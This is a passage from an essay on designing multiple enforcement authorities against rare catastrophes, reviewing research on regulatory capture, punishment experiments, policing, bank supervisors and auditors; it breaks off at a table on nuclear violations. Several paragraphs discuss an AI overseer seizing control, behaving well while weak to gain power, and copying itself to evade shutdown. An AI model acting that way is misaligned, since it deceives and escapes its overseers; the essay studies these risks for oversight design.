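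Hiriart and colleagues assume at first that the two monitors don't collude and that each expects the other to be honest. If the firm can plan to bribe both, the government has to pay the second monitor as well, and separating the monitors is better only in some cases. The larger difficulty for rare, severe abuses is that an investigation after the catastrophe comes too late. Investigations would be more useful after near misses, such as a leak that infected nobody or a plot that failed.

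Firms can capture a regulator without a secret deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) analyses firms that hire lenient officials when they leave government. Because the hiring is legal and public, other officials can see that leniency is rewarded. The paper cites research on American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the law firms that later employed them. An AI inspector can't take a job in industry, but the company that supplies it wants its contract renewed. If governments prefer suppliers whose inspectors cause little trouble, many formally independent authorities could become lenient together.

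De Chiara and Schwarz recommend barring officials from working in the industry only if they reported no evidence against the firm. This rule would work badly for crimes that hardly anyone commits. Almost every honest inspector of biological laboratories would find nothing and be barred, and the easiest way to avoid that would be to fabricate evidence. The paper's main model assumes that officials cannot do this.

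If each of three authorities has an independent 2% chance of being captured, there is a 0.0008% chance that all three are captured and a 5.9% chance that at least one is. Which figure matters depends on what a captured authority can do.

| Authorities needed for a raid | Chance that captured bodies can block it | Chance that captured bodies can order one by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
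| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

A single overseer with the same 2% risk would have 2% in both columns, so the majority rule is about 17 times safer in each. But a 1% chance that one supplier controls all three authorities would raise every figure in the table to at least 1%. An offender would also pick the easiest authority to corrupt, so rules that let one body block action are worse than the table suggests. With 195 authorities instead of three, the chance that at least one is captured is 98%, so a system of many authorities has to be able to function while some of them are captured.

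### Who guards the guardian?

Authorities that watch each other can expose capture, but they can also trade favours. In Laffont and Meleu's model in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design* (1997), better information about each other can leave the people they work for worse off, and it may be better to have only one supervise the other. *Non Monetary Collusion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superiors and subordinates who report on each other. It finds that hiring someone whose only task is to monitor can break up the exchange of favours, though this leaves open who would watch the monitor.

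In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) considers the problem that if every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. He thinks it can end in several ways. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have the power to discipline corrupt officials and values that keep them from being corrupt themselves. Voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate abuse. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption, as when senior officials ran a sting against a bribery ring partly to advance their careers. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, with the first watching the third. Finally, some punishments need no guards, such as leaving an offender on an island without a boat.

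On one definition, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. Suppose an official's position is worth *S*, abusing it would bring an extra *B*, and discovery means losing both. The official obeys if the chance of discovery is greater than *B*/(*S* + *B*). If the position is worth 10 and a bribe is worth 5, the chance must be above one third. If the official is an AI overseer whose position is also worth 10, but which would gain 990 by seizing control, the chance must be above 99%, and the AI may be running the system meant to detect the seizure.

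Capture theory assumes that someone has to corrupt the regulator. An AI whose values are wrong from the start needs no bribe, so there would be no payment to trace, and arranging regulators to make bribery more expensive would not help. While the AI is weak, it may obey in order to gain power, as an ambitious official might, so years of good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would act once it had more.

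Most of Hurwicz's remedies work less well when the overseer is an AI. A well-aligned AI would be an ideal intervenor, but people choose honest judges partly by watching how they behave, and a misaligned AI could behave just as well. Voters can dismiss an overseer only if something other than the overseer enforces the result. A circle of three AIs might work if their values were independent and no member could overpower the other two, but three copies of one model could all be wrong in the same way. Cutting the power depends least on the AI's values. It works if somebody else controls the switch and the AI has not already copied itself to another site.

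## Laboratory experiments: one punisher, many punishers or a vote

The models so far assume how watchers behave. Economists have also paid people, mostly students, to play a public goods game. Everyone does well if all contribute to a common project, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. In many versions, players can then pay to punish one another.

Punishment can greatly increase contributions to a group. Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) report in *Promoting Cooperation* that players in an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter contributed about 25% of their money when they could not punish and 67% when they could. It is harder to decide who should hold the power to punish.

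### One round of the game

In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) put 480 students into groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round every player received 50 points and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each contribution gave 15 points to every player in the group, including the contributor. Each player earned 50 points if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did. If only one player refused, that player earned 110 and the others earned 60.

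The players then saw a record of who had contributed, and could punish each other under one of three rules. With individual punishment, any player could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. With majority voting, if at least three of the other four voted to punish a player, that player lost 60 points and each of the four paid 5. With "dictator" punishment, the computer picked one of the other four at random for each possible target, and that player decided for all four, with the same penalty and costs as a vote.

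A player gains 35 points by refusing to contribute, so two individual punishers take away too few points to make refusing unprofitable. Three individual punishers take away enough, and so does a majority vote.

In some groups the record was always accurate. In others, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as a refusal. The table gives the averages per player per round.

| Who punishes | Contribution, accurate record | Profit, accurate record | Contribution, record with errors | Profit, record with errors |
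|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 23.3 | 53.7 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| A majority vote | 36.8 | 65.2 | 27.6 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 27.6 | 49.6 | 21.0 | 45.9 |

If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have earned 50 points. Players in groups with a random punisher earned slightly less, because the punishments destroyed more points than the extra cooperation created.

Profits were significantly higher under voting than under either alternative, both with and without errors. The effect of voting on contributions is less certain, because when the record contained errors, contributions under voting were not significantly higher than under a random punisher, and the difference from individual punishment just missed significance at the 5% level. Individual punishment and the random punisher did not differ significantly in contributions or profits. Errors reduced profits significantly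 only under voting, where profits were higher to begin with. With 14 to 18 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

### How a vote filters out revenge

Some players punish people who contributed. One motive is revenge, since a free rider who has just lost points may suspect that the contributors took them. Suppose one of the other four players wants revenge on a contributor and the rest do not. With individual punishment, the contributor loses 15 points. With a random punisher, the contributor has a one-in-four chance of losing 60, which is also an average loss of 15. With voting, the contributor loses nothing, because the avenger needs two other players to vote the same way.

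The results fit this explanation. When the record was accurate, contributors lost an average of 2.1 points a round to individual punishers and none under voting. Those who refused to contribute lost about the same under both rules, 9.4 and 9.1 points. Some players voted to punish contributors, but they were never a majority. Even players who had refused were more likely to vote to punish others who had refused than to punish contributors.

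Retaliation can weaken peer punishment among organisations as well as individuals. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) let players strike back at those who had punished them, and found that peer punishment had only a limited effect, whether individuals or teams made the decisions. A state thinking of accusing a powerful neighbour also has to worry about retaliation.

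The voting rule also had the advantage that all four voters paid the same 5 points whenever a majority punished someone, so nobody could save money by leaving the punishing to others. An alliance of authorities that votes on raids would need a common budget to get this benefit.

The filter may also depend on a stable group. In an experiment cited by Ambrus and Greiner, players met new partners every round, and voting produced less cooperation than individual punishment.

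### One punisher who keeps the job

*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) tested a closer model of a single overseer than a random member who decides one case and then returns to the group. The experiment divided 240 students into groups of four contributors and one "authority", who could not contribute but shared in the proceeds. Only the authority could punish in half the groups, and only the contributors could in the rest. The groups played 30 rounds with signals about each contribution that were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. A wrong signal could make a contribution look larger or smaller than it was.

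The authorities showed no significant tendency to punish people for contributing more than the average, while peers with the power to punish sometimes did. But the authorities' restraint did not increase cooperation. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two systems when signals were always right or right only half the time. When signals were 75% accurate, groups with peer punishment punished more in the first half of the game and contributed more in the second, but total earnings did not differ significantly.

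There were only eight groups in each condition, and with perfect signals most contributions were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Still, the authority's restraint is interesting because the random punishers in the Australian experiment punished contributors more heavily than individual punishers did. A likely reason is that the authority stood outside the contest, so it had no refusals of its own to feel embarrassed about and nobody could punish it back.

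Giving one player all the power to punish can work badly. Nosenzo and Sefton put 150 people into groups of three for ten rounds, and in one version a randomly chosen member of each group was the only one who could punish for the whole game. Players in that version contributed 55% of their money, which was not significantly different from the 43% they contributed when nobody could punish. When everyone could punish, they contributed 89%. The central punishers also punished above-average contributors more often than peers did.

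Four of the ten groups with a central punisher contributed about as often as the groups with peer punishment, while the other six resembled groups with no punishment. Some punishers contributed fully and punished free riders, but others punished badly or not at all.

For a single overseer, this spread matters more than the average. Ten small groups with separate punishers will include some good ones, but a world with one overseer depends on that one being good. Nosenzo and Sefton offer some evidence that rotation helps. When O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt had a new member do the punishing each round, contributions were about as high as with peer punishment, and earnings were higher. When Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter kept one person in the job throughout, contributions were 33%, compared with 56% under peer punishment. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a group can recover from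 a bad punisher much more easily if the term lasts one round.

### When people choose a central authority

People's willingness to accept a central authority depends on how accurate its information is. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups of five in China try both peer punishment and automatic fines, then vote four times on which to use. A computer fined anyone recorded as a free rider, and everybody paid a fixed fee for the service. In some groups the record was wrong 10% of the time, both missing free riders and falsely accusing contributors.

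About half the groups chose the computer when all records were accurate. More than 90% chose it when only the peers' records contained errors, about 30% when only the computer's records did, and about 70% when both did. Of these three differences from the result with accurate records, only the increase to more than 90% was statistically significant overall.

Errors reduced average earnings by about 12% under the computer and about 20% under peer punishment. One reason is that peers became more hesitant to punish. Free riding earned a player an extra 12 points. With accurate records, peers took 11.2 points more from a free rider than from a contributor, which almost cancelled the gain. With errors, the gap fell to 6.8 points, partly because peers punished more contributors by mistake and partly because they punished free riders less. Markussen and colleagues suggest that many people have scruples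 about punishing someone who may be innocent.

The computer fined everyone on its list 16 points, so with a 10% error rate a free rider could expect to lose 14.4 points and a contributor 1.6. The difference of 12.8 points was still just enough to deter free riding, but an error rate above 12.5% would have made it too small.

This machine resembles the narrow overseer because it applied one published rule and could do nothing else. The experiment therefore shows how people might respond to an overseer that stays within its limits, but it did not test whether a real overseer would stay within them.

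Participants trusted human authorities less. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) formed 30 populations of ten citizens and one authority. Every four rounds, citizens could move freely between central punishment, peer punishment and no punishment. Over the whole game, citizens chose peer punishment most often when signals were always accurate, and no punishment most often when signals were right half the time. When signals were 90% accurate, the three systems attracted similar shares of citizens.

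Much depended on the particular authority. Nicklisch and colleagues classed an authority as good if it was less likely than the peers to punish people who appeared to have contributed more than average. When signals contained errors, good authorities attracted more citizens than either alternative by the end of the game, though at 90% accuracy only four of the ten authorities were good by this measure. With perfect information, even good authorities did not attract a majority. Bad authorities kept losing people, and most of the time more than half of their citizens were newcomers.

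Citizens could discipline an authority by leaving, because its pay depended on having citizens who contributed. A system with several authorities could keep that pressure on them, unlike a single world overseer, as long as the places people moved to were not safe havens for serious crimes.

### Separating watching from punishing

Policing involves both monitoring and punishment, which these experiments mostly treat as one job. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) varied them separately in an online game with 932 people in groups of four. Each member had 10 tokens and broke the rule by contributing fewer than 8. In some groups everybody had to pay one token for monitoring, and in others each member chose whether to pay. In some versions, each of the other members could then take 2 tokens from a rule-breaker, and in others rule-breakers were automatically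 fined 6. In a further version, the only possible fine was one that rule-breakers imposed on themselves.

Contributions were highest under the automatic fine, averaging 7.8 tokens with compulsory monitoring and 7.9 with voluntary monitoring. They averaged 7.2 and 7.0 under peer punishment, and 6.6 when there was no monitoring and people could only fine themselves. How groups organised the monitoring made no significant difference to contributions, and monitoring without a credible punishment did not increase them.

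The result is better evidence for automatic punishment than for central punishment. The automatic fine was usually heavier than the punishment peers imposed, which may explain much of its success. It also could not be imposed on players who had complied, because the rules let nobody punish them.

The voluntary monitoring result is the more encouraging one for overlapping authorities. With the automatic fine, only one member had to pay for the system to work for everyone, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Contributions were still as high as when everybody had to pay, which suggests that somebody usually volunteered. But monitoring cost only one token, and the groups had only four members.

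In this experiment, unlike the Australian one, a member's behaviour stayed hidden a third of the time, so a free rider could expect to lose at most 4 tokens while saving 4.8. Many people obeyed anyway, as people often do when a rule seems fair or others are following it.

### Bribes and stolen funds

In most of these experiments, nobody could bribe the punisher. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) found that contributions fell by 25% when leaders could take bribes. Giving leaders more power usually increases contributions in such games, but here it reduced them. People who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more likely to accept bribes.

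This is a reason to be cautious about strengthening an enforcer before anyone knows whether it is honest. Transparency does not always help either. According to the magazine Nautilus, it increased contributions when leaders were strong or the potential gains from cooperation were large. When leaders were weak and the gains were small, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made matters worse. The result concerns leaders acting alone, so it does not show whether dividing the work among several bribable punishers would have protected the group.

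An official who controls the money can also take it. In *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game* (Camera, Charness and colleagues, 2025), players first contributed, and then one of them decided whether to invest the contributions in the public good or keep them. Groups did worse than in the ordinary game, where nobody is in charge. This supports giving an overseer a short list of powers, with no general control over what people produce.

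### From common refusals to rare catastrophes

Refusing to contribute is a mild and frequent offence. Even under voting with accurate records, the best of the Australian conditions, players refused in about 27% of their decisions. A group can still earn a good profit at that rate because the others lose only 15 points from each refusal. Success by that standard is therefore weak evidence that a system could prevent a pandemic.

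Frequent offences also make an unreliable record look better than it is. When the Australian record contained errors, players under voting refused about 45% of the time, so roughly nine out of ten people listed as refusing had really refused. A majority that trusted the record was usually right. With an offence as rare as making a pandemic pathogen, nearly everyone on such a list would be innocent.

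The Australian experiment also removed the main disadvantage of voting, that more offenders escape, because its errors could make a contributor look guilty but could never hide a refusal to contribute.

In all five experiments with faulty information, the watchers in a group received the same signals, so any error in the record reached all of them, as with a shared blind spot. Voting could stop a vengeful player, but it could not improve detection by combining independent evidence. These experiments are therefore better evidence about abuse by enforcers than about missed harms. They give some reason to require a majority before anyone uses force, provided that the members don't all have the same grudge.

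The punishers were also students who knew no more than the people they judged, whereas an AI overseer might know far more. The Chinese groups' strong preference for the better-informed system suggests that many people could support such an overseer for that reason. But the punishers in the laboratory had very little power. The heaviest penalty a player could suffer in one round of the Australian experiment was A$1.20, and the session ended after about an hour, so no punisher had the chance to seize lasting control.

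## Field studies of police forces, village monitors and bank supervisors

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police forces to test a belief popular among American reformers, that a metropolitan area with dozens of small forces would do better with a few large ones. Reformers had proposed cutting the number of agencies by as much as 90%. According to *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976), none of the main proposals cited any empirical evidence.

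### Small forces and large ones

The first study took place in Indianapolis in 1970. Three small towns, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, bordered the area that the city's police covered. Each had 12,000 to 16,000 people and between 18 and 25 officers. The researchers matched each town with the city neighbourhood next to it, which had similar houses and incomes but relied on the city's force of more than 1,100 officers. They asked residents of both about crime and the police.

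Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) report in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* that the large city force did no better than the small town forces on any measure. People in the city neighbourhoods suffered more crime, got help less often and waited longer for it. But the towns spent more, about $12.76 per person against $10.72, and that alone may explain their better results. The towns put more of their money into patrols, while the city put more into detectives and supervisors.

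Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville found the same pattern. Police in the matched areas stopped residents at almost identical rates, so the small forces do not appear to have gained local approval by being lenient. Near Chicago, the researchers compared two poor, black villages with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per person on policing, yet its residents were no more likely to report good experiences.

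The 1972 St. Louis study was larger, with 44 neighbourhoods. The table shows the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average on some of the study's measures.

| Measure | Forces of 10 officers or fewer (9 areas) | Forces of 11 to 76 (24 areas) | Forces of 436 or 2,200 (11 areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More people helped by the police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
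| More people who say police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More people who rate the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Fewer people who know someone the police mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized forces gave the best service, and the smallest had the least crime. Large forces did better only on mistreatment. The evidence for this potentially important exception is weak, because it rests on seven large-force areas out of eleven and because people in a small town are more likely to hear about a neighbour's bad experience.

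None of these studies assigned police forces at random, so residents of a self-governing suburb may differ from their neighbours across the city line in ways the matching missed. The researchers also reanalysed a national survey, with less clear results. Residents of larger jurisdictions reported worse service, but metropolitan areas with more forces in total seemed to pay more for the same quality.

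Still, advocates of merging police forces had predicted clear gains from size, and repeated studies failed to find them. On burglaries and police response times, the evidence favors small forces.

### One laboratory for many forces

Small police forces share specialist services. Ostrom and colleagues surveyed 80 metropolitan areas and counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Only 83 crime laboratories served all of them, and state governments ran nearly half of these. Regional academies trained many of the recruits. Critics were mostly wrong to assume that hundreds of tiny departments were each trying to pay for their own specialists.

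Police agencies also cooperated more than critics had claimed. About nine in ten gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, often without a formal agreement, and small agencies were more likely to do so than large ones. At least 30 states let officers chase a suspect anywhere in the state in some circumstances. But these forces shared courts and a body of law, and rival countries might not cooperate so readily.

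Policing a rare, severe abuse is probably more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street. It needs expensive expertise that any one town would hardly ever use. The Reedley officer could find the freezers but needed someone else to identify what was in them. Overlapping authorities could share such a laboratory, as the American police forces did, but they would then all miss whatever it missed.

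The survey also reveals a limit in the whole research programme, because agencies that covered the same area had usually divided the work. In some towns the local police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police kept to the motorways and major highways. Once Ostrom and colleagues had allowed for these arrangements, they found negligible duplication.

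This is good for taxpayers, but it means that hardly any of these places had two forces watching for the same thing at the same time, so the police studies can't show how often a second force catches what the first one missed. They do show that many small authorities can do ordinary work well when each covers its own area and can call on a specialist.

### When the larger authority has the money

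The Ostrom group's findings encouraged supporters of community policing, in which officers work with residents to set priorities and solve local problems. American cities adopted it widely, but Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, accept that it has been generally ineffective and often unsustainable. They blame the relationship between levels of government. Federal initiatives took priority over local ones, police forces became more militarized, and the partnerships with residents eroded.

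This explanation deserves a little suspicion, because supporters of local policing can use it to blame the centre for every local failure. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for nested authorities after AGI. A world body that supplied the money or the AI inspectors could set the priorities of every national police force while leaving each one formally independent. There would appear to be many separate watchers, but they would all look for whatever the world body cared about that year.

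Community policing has also failed outside Washington. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, ran coordinated experiments with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. They randomly chose which areas would get more patrols, public meetings, hotlines or problem-solving by officers, with the mix adapted to each country. The programmes covered about nine million people, and the researchers afterwards interviewed 18,382 citizens and 874 officers.

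Crime did not fall in any of the six places, and people did not cooperate more with the police. On the survey measure, the estimates rule out an average fall in crime of more than 0.078 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of results around their average). Earlier trials of problem-oriented policing, mostly in rich countries, had typically cut crime by about 0.25 standard deviations. Overall opinions of the police rose by 0.051 standard deviations, which chance could explain, though people in Liberia and Pakistan did come to think better of the officers' intentions.

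The police had volunteered for the project, so the researchers expected better compliance than usual. The police held meetings, some with hundreds of people, but added very few foot patrols. In Pakistan the police followed up fewer than a quarter of the problems the community forums selected, partly because the law barred them from investigating many of those problems. One officer took complaints to the head of the station and reported that "he ignores them and gives us other tasks to do." Officers there typically moved to another post after a month.

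The programmes lasted only 6 to 17 months, and Blair and colleagues acknowledge that police culture may take longer to change. The trials also did not compare a central force with a local one, because the same police worked in both groups of areas. They tested whether more contact between the public and the police improves enforcement. It did not where officers had little reason or ability to act on what they heard. A network of very good AI sensors could fail to improve enforcement for the same reason.

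### Villagers as monitors

Monitoring by the people who live with a problem has done somewhat better. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Outsiders introduced monitoring in 400 communities and left another 347 without it. Elinor Ostrom's case studies had found monitoring in many communities that managed forests or water well, but those communities had often set it up themselves and might have succeeded without it. The trials avoid this problem because they assigned monitoring at random.

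The resource was a forest in three countries, groundwater in two, and polluted surface water in Chinese cities. As Bhumi Purohit explains in a policy brief of the same title, the organisers trained and paid local monitors and had them report to their neighbours for at least a year. In every country except Brazil, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in each quarter.

On average, monitoring reduced use of the resource and made people more satisfied and better informed, though Slough and colleagues call the gains modest. The effects were largest where overuse was worst. People's own commitment to protecting the resource did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru. The forest studies in Liberia and Uganda found no overall reduction in forest use, but the study among indigenous communities in Peru found less forest loss.

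The Ugandan trial may be the most useful of the six for thinking about safe havens. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) studied 110 villages where the rules already forbade cutting whole trees. Six residents in each monitored village walked set paths into the forest every month and recorded stumps, cut branches, grazing animals and charcoal production. They presented the results at a village meeting and put up a poster. The monitoring had no significant effect on overall forest use, and the estimate was under a tenth of a standard deviation.

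Satellite images suggest that monitoring may have pushed forest clearing into unmonitored areas. Along the monitored paths, about 0.2% of the forest disappeared, compared with 0.4% in the villages without monitors. That saved roughly 450 square metres of forest per village, though the result is statistically fragile. Outside the monitored areas, villages with monitors lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more than the others, including forest next to neighbouring villages that were not in the study.

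Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their cutting to places where nobody would catch them. Displacement cannot easily explain all of the extra loss, which was 28 times the saving, because cutting that merely moves should leave the total about the same. But less cutting on the monitored paths and more elsewhere is what one would expect if people respond to the risk of punishment. A researcher who had looked only at the monitored paths would have concluded that monitoring reduced cutting overall.

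If villagers with axes can find the gap in a local monitoring scheme, a well-advised group with a laboratory probably can too.

### Who watches the village leader?

The people in charge of a forest can steal from it, so overuse by ordinary members is only part of the problem. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of monitoring these leaders. In the Adaba-Dodola forest in Ethiopia, 132 groups of up to 30 households manage their own blocks of forest under contracts with the government. Local elites usually run the groups, and some leaders have sold timber on the side or diverted group income. Nearly 70% of the groups had no internal committee to check on their leader.

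Some groups got help monitoring the forest and judging their leader, whom they could remove by secret ballot. In others, government officials did the monitoring. Depending on the group, the officials either dismissed leaders who performed badly or rewarded good ones with a solar panel worth $60. Other groups carried on as before.

Monitoring by members had no effect on the forest, but monitoring by officials improved it, apparently because leaders worked harder to protect it and members then joined in. This suggests that local people cannot always police their own leaders. A secret ballot may do little to help people who depend on or fear the leader they are voting against.

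Kahsay and colleagues say their result is not an argument for taking forests away from communities. The groups still ran the forests, and after a dismissal the members elected the next leader. So the experiment supports something close to a nested order, in which a larger authority checks that the smaller one is doing its job. It does not show that the larger authority is honest, because the officials had little to gain from protecting a bad leader of 30 households, and nobody in the experiment had to remove a bad official.

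Results of this kind also do not always replicate. *The power of information in community monitoring*, by the poverty research network J-PAL, describes an earlier Ugandan experiment that used meetings and report cards to inform communities about the performance of their health clinics and help them hold the staff to account. After a year, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than elsewhere. A later trial modelled closely on the first covered 376 health centres and found no effect on child deaths. One good experiment may therefore be a weak basis for designing a global enforcement system.

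### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking offers better evidence for the present question than the police and forest studies, which compare places. In banking, two independent authorities inspect the same institution under the same rules. A bank with a state charter answers both to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks the two alternate, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

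In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this schedule as a natural experiment. Normally, a supervisor that finds more problems than another may be tougher, or may just have been sent to worse banks. Here the schedule sets whose turn it is, so a difference that keeps appearing at the same banks must come from the supervisors.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states then undid some of this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital held against losses. Since the same bank could get a better or worse rating depending on which supervisor had examined it last, at least one set of ratings must have been systematically off.

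It may have been the lenient set. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors had higher rates of bank failure, and their banks were less likely to repay the government aid they received during the financial crisis. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings. The rotation shows that state and federal supervisors behave differently at the same bank, whereas the link with failure comes from comparing states, which differ in many other ways. A state whose economy depended on a housing boom might have had both lenient supervisors and more failures.

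Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the leniency. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, perhaps because a bank that has to raise capital may stop lending to local businesses. Differences in staff and money explained some of the gap. They found little sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, the first explanation that theories of capture would suggest. An authority can therefore become more lenient even if everyone in it is honest, because strictness would hurt people its staff know.

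State supervisors can reasonably argue that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. They may know a bank's borrowers better than a federal examiner does, and a harsh rating in a recession can itself do damage. Federal supervisors may have missed fewer troubled banks but raised more false alarms. The evidence on bank failures weakens this argument but does not refute it.

*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) later used the measure of leniency that the rotation made possible, and found that strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct misleading financial reports. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue, 2024) finds that individual examiners disagree a good deal, partly because they put heavy weight on a subjective opinion of the bank's managers. Moderate limits on their discretion would have made their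 ratings more informative, but a simple algorithm predicted the health of banks less well than the examiners did. That algorithm was far cruder than present AI, so its performance is weak evidence about whether an AI supervisor would do better.

The overlap let a strict supervisor correct a lenient one within a year or two. It also revealed the leniency, as one would expect from Landau's argument for duplication.

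But taking turns is a weak form of overlap. Suppose a strict inspector misses 10% of illegal laboratories and a lenient one misses 50%. If both inspect every laboratory and their misses are independent, together they miss only 5%. If they alternate, they miss an average of 30% per visit, and an offender who knows the schedule can do the dangerous work in the lenient inspector's year, with a 50% chance of escaping detection. A bank usually takes years to fail, so the next supervisor often arrives in time, but someone making a pathogen may need only weeks and could finish before the strict inspector's turn.

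### Who pays the auditor?

Independent watchers may also compete to be lenient, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

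The researchers had other technicians repeat the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Even if every factory they named was over the limit, they had missed about 88% of the violators. Many of their readings fell just under the legal limit, as one would expect if they were making the numbers up.

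For about half of the 473 factories, the researchers changed the auditors' terms of work. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had some of their readings checked. In the second year they also paid more for accuracy. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories under the new terms then cut their pollution.

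Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The checks may have had as much effect as the method of payment. But it is fairly clear that the old system failed partly because it had many independent auditors, since an auditor who told the truth could expect to lose the client to one who didn't.

The same would be true of AI inspectors if the owners of laboratories and data centres could choose among them. Adding a tenth supplier would give them one more chance to find a lenient one. The reform in Gujarat kept the separate auditors but no longer let factories choose them. This required a central body to assign the work, hold the money and check the readings. That body needed much less power than a single overseer would, though whoever controlled it could have corrupted the whole scheme.

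### How many catastrophes would a trial need?

The case for one large enforcer is weak for everyday offences, because small police forces did ordinary police work at least as well as large ones. Monitoring worked best when backed by an outsider who could dismiss a bad leader or check an auditor's figures, and who did not depend on the people being inspected.

Nobody can run the same trials for pandemics. Suppose researchers divided the world into two equal groups of jurisdictions to test whether one system of enforcement allows only half as many catastrophes as another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need to wait for about 70 catastrophes, some 46 in one group and 23 in the other. Even then, they would have shown only that the better system halves the risk, when the aim is to remove nearly all of it.

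A trial of ordinary size is too small to test how well a system prevents very rare harms. The six-country monitoring study followed 747 communities for about a year. If one community in 100,000 hosted a plot to cause a pandemic each year, a study that large would have less than a 1% chance of including even one plot. Without a plot, every system tested would have a perfect record, even one that ignored all warnings.

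Of the harms in these studies, bank failures come closest to being rare and severe, so the link between lenient supervision and failure is some evidence about such harms. But hundreds of American banks failed in the years after 2008, which gave researchers enough cases to study, and insurance protected most depositors. Penalties could also deter most of the offenders in these studies, unlike Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A factory owner in Gujarat wanted to stay in business, and a villager who feared a fine could cut wood elsewhere.

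The rechecks in Gujarat suggest a better approach than waiting for disasters and counting them. The researchers measured how often the watchers told the truth in cases where the researchers already knew the answer. An authority could do the same for rare crimes by placing fake orders for dangerous DNA, or by hiding a harmless copy of a forbidden program in a data centre, and seeing who notices. A few thousand such tests might provide the record of stopped attempts that real pandemics never will, but the tests would cover only the tricks that the testers had thought of.

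## The record of regimes against nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running attempt to police a rare, severe act through several authorities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that they keep this promise.

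### How safeguards divide the work

Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The operator of a plant weighs the uranium that enters and leaves, and a national authority sends the accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing some and taking samples. They leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They are mainly concerned with the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb, which for highly enriched uranium means 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that it aims to detect such a loss within a month.

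Accounts can't reveal undeclared plants. Finding those falls largely to foreign intelligence services, which have satellites and informants and can tell the agency what they learn. Inspectors have a right of entry but can't punish violations. If they confirm one, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either, and these governments often have allies to protect.

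### Who found the violations

Five countries are known to have run large secret programmes while they belonged to the treaty. The dates below are approximate.

| Country | Secret work began | Who exposed it | Delay |
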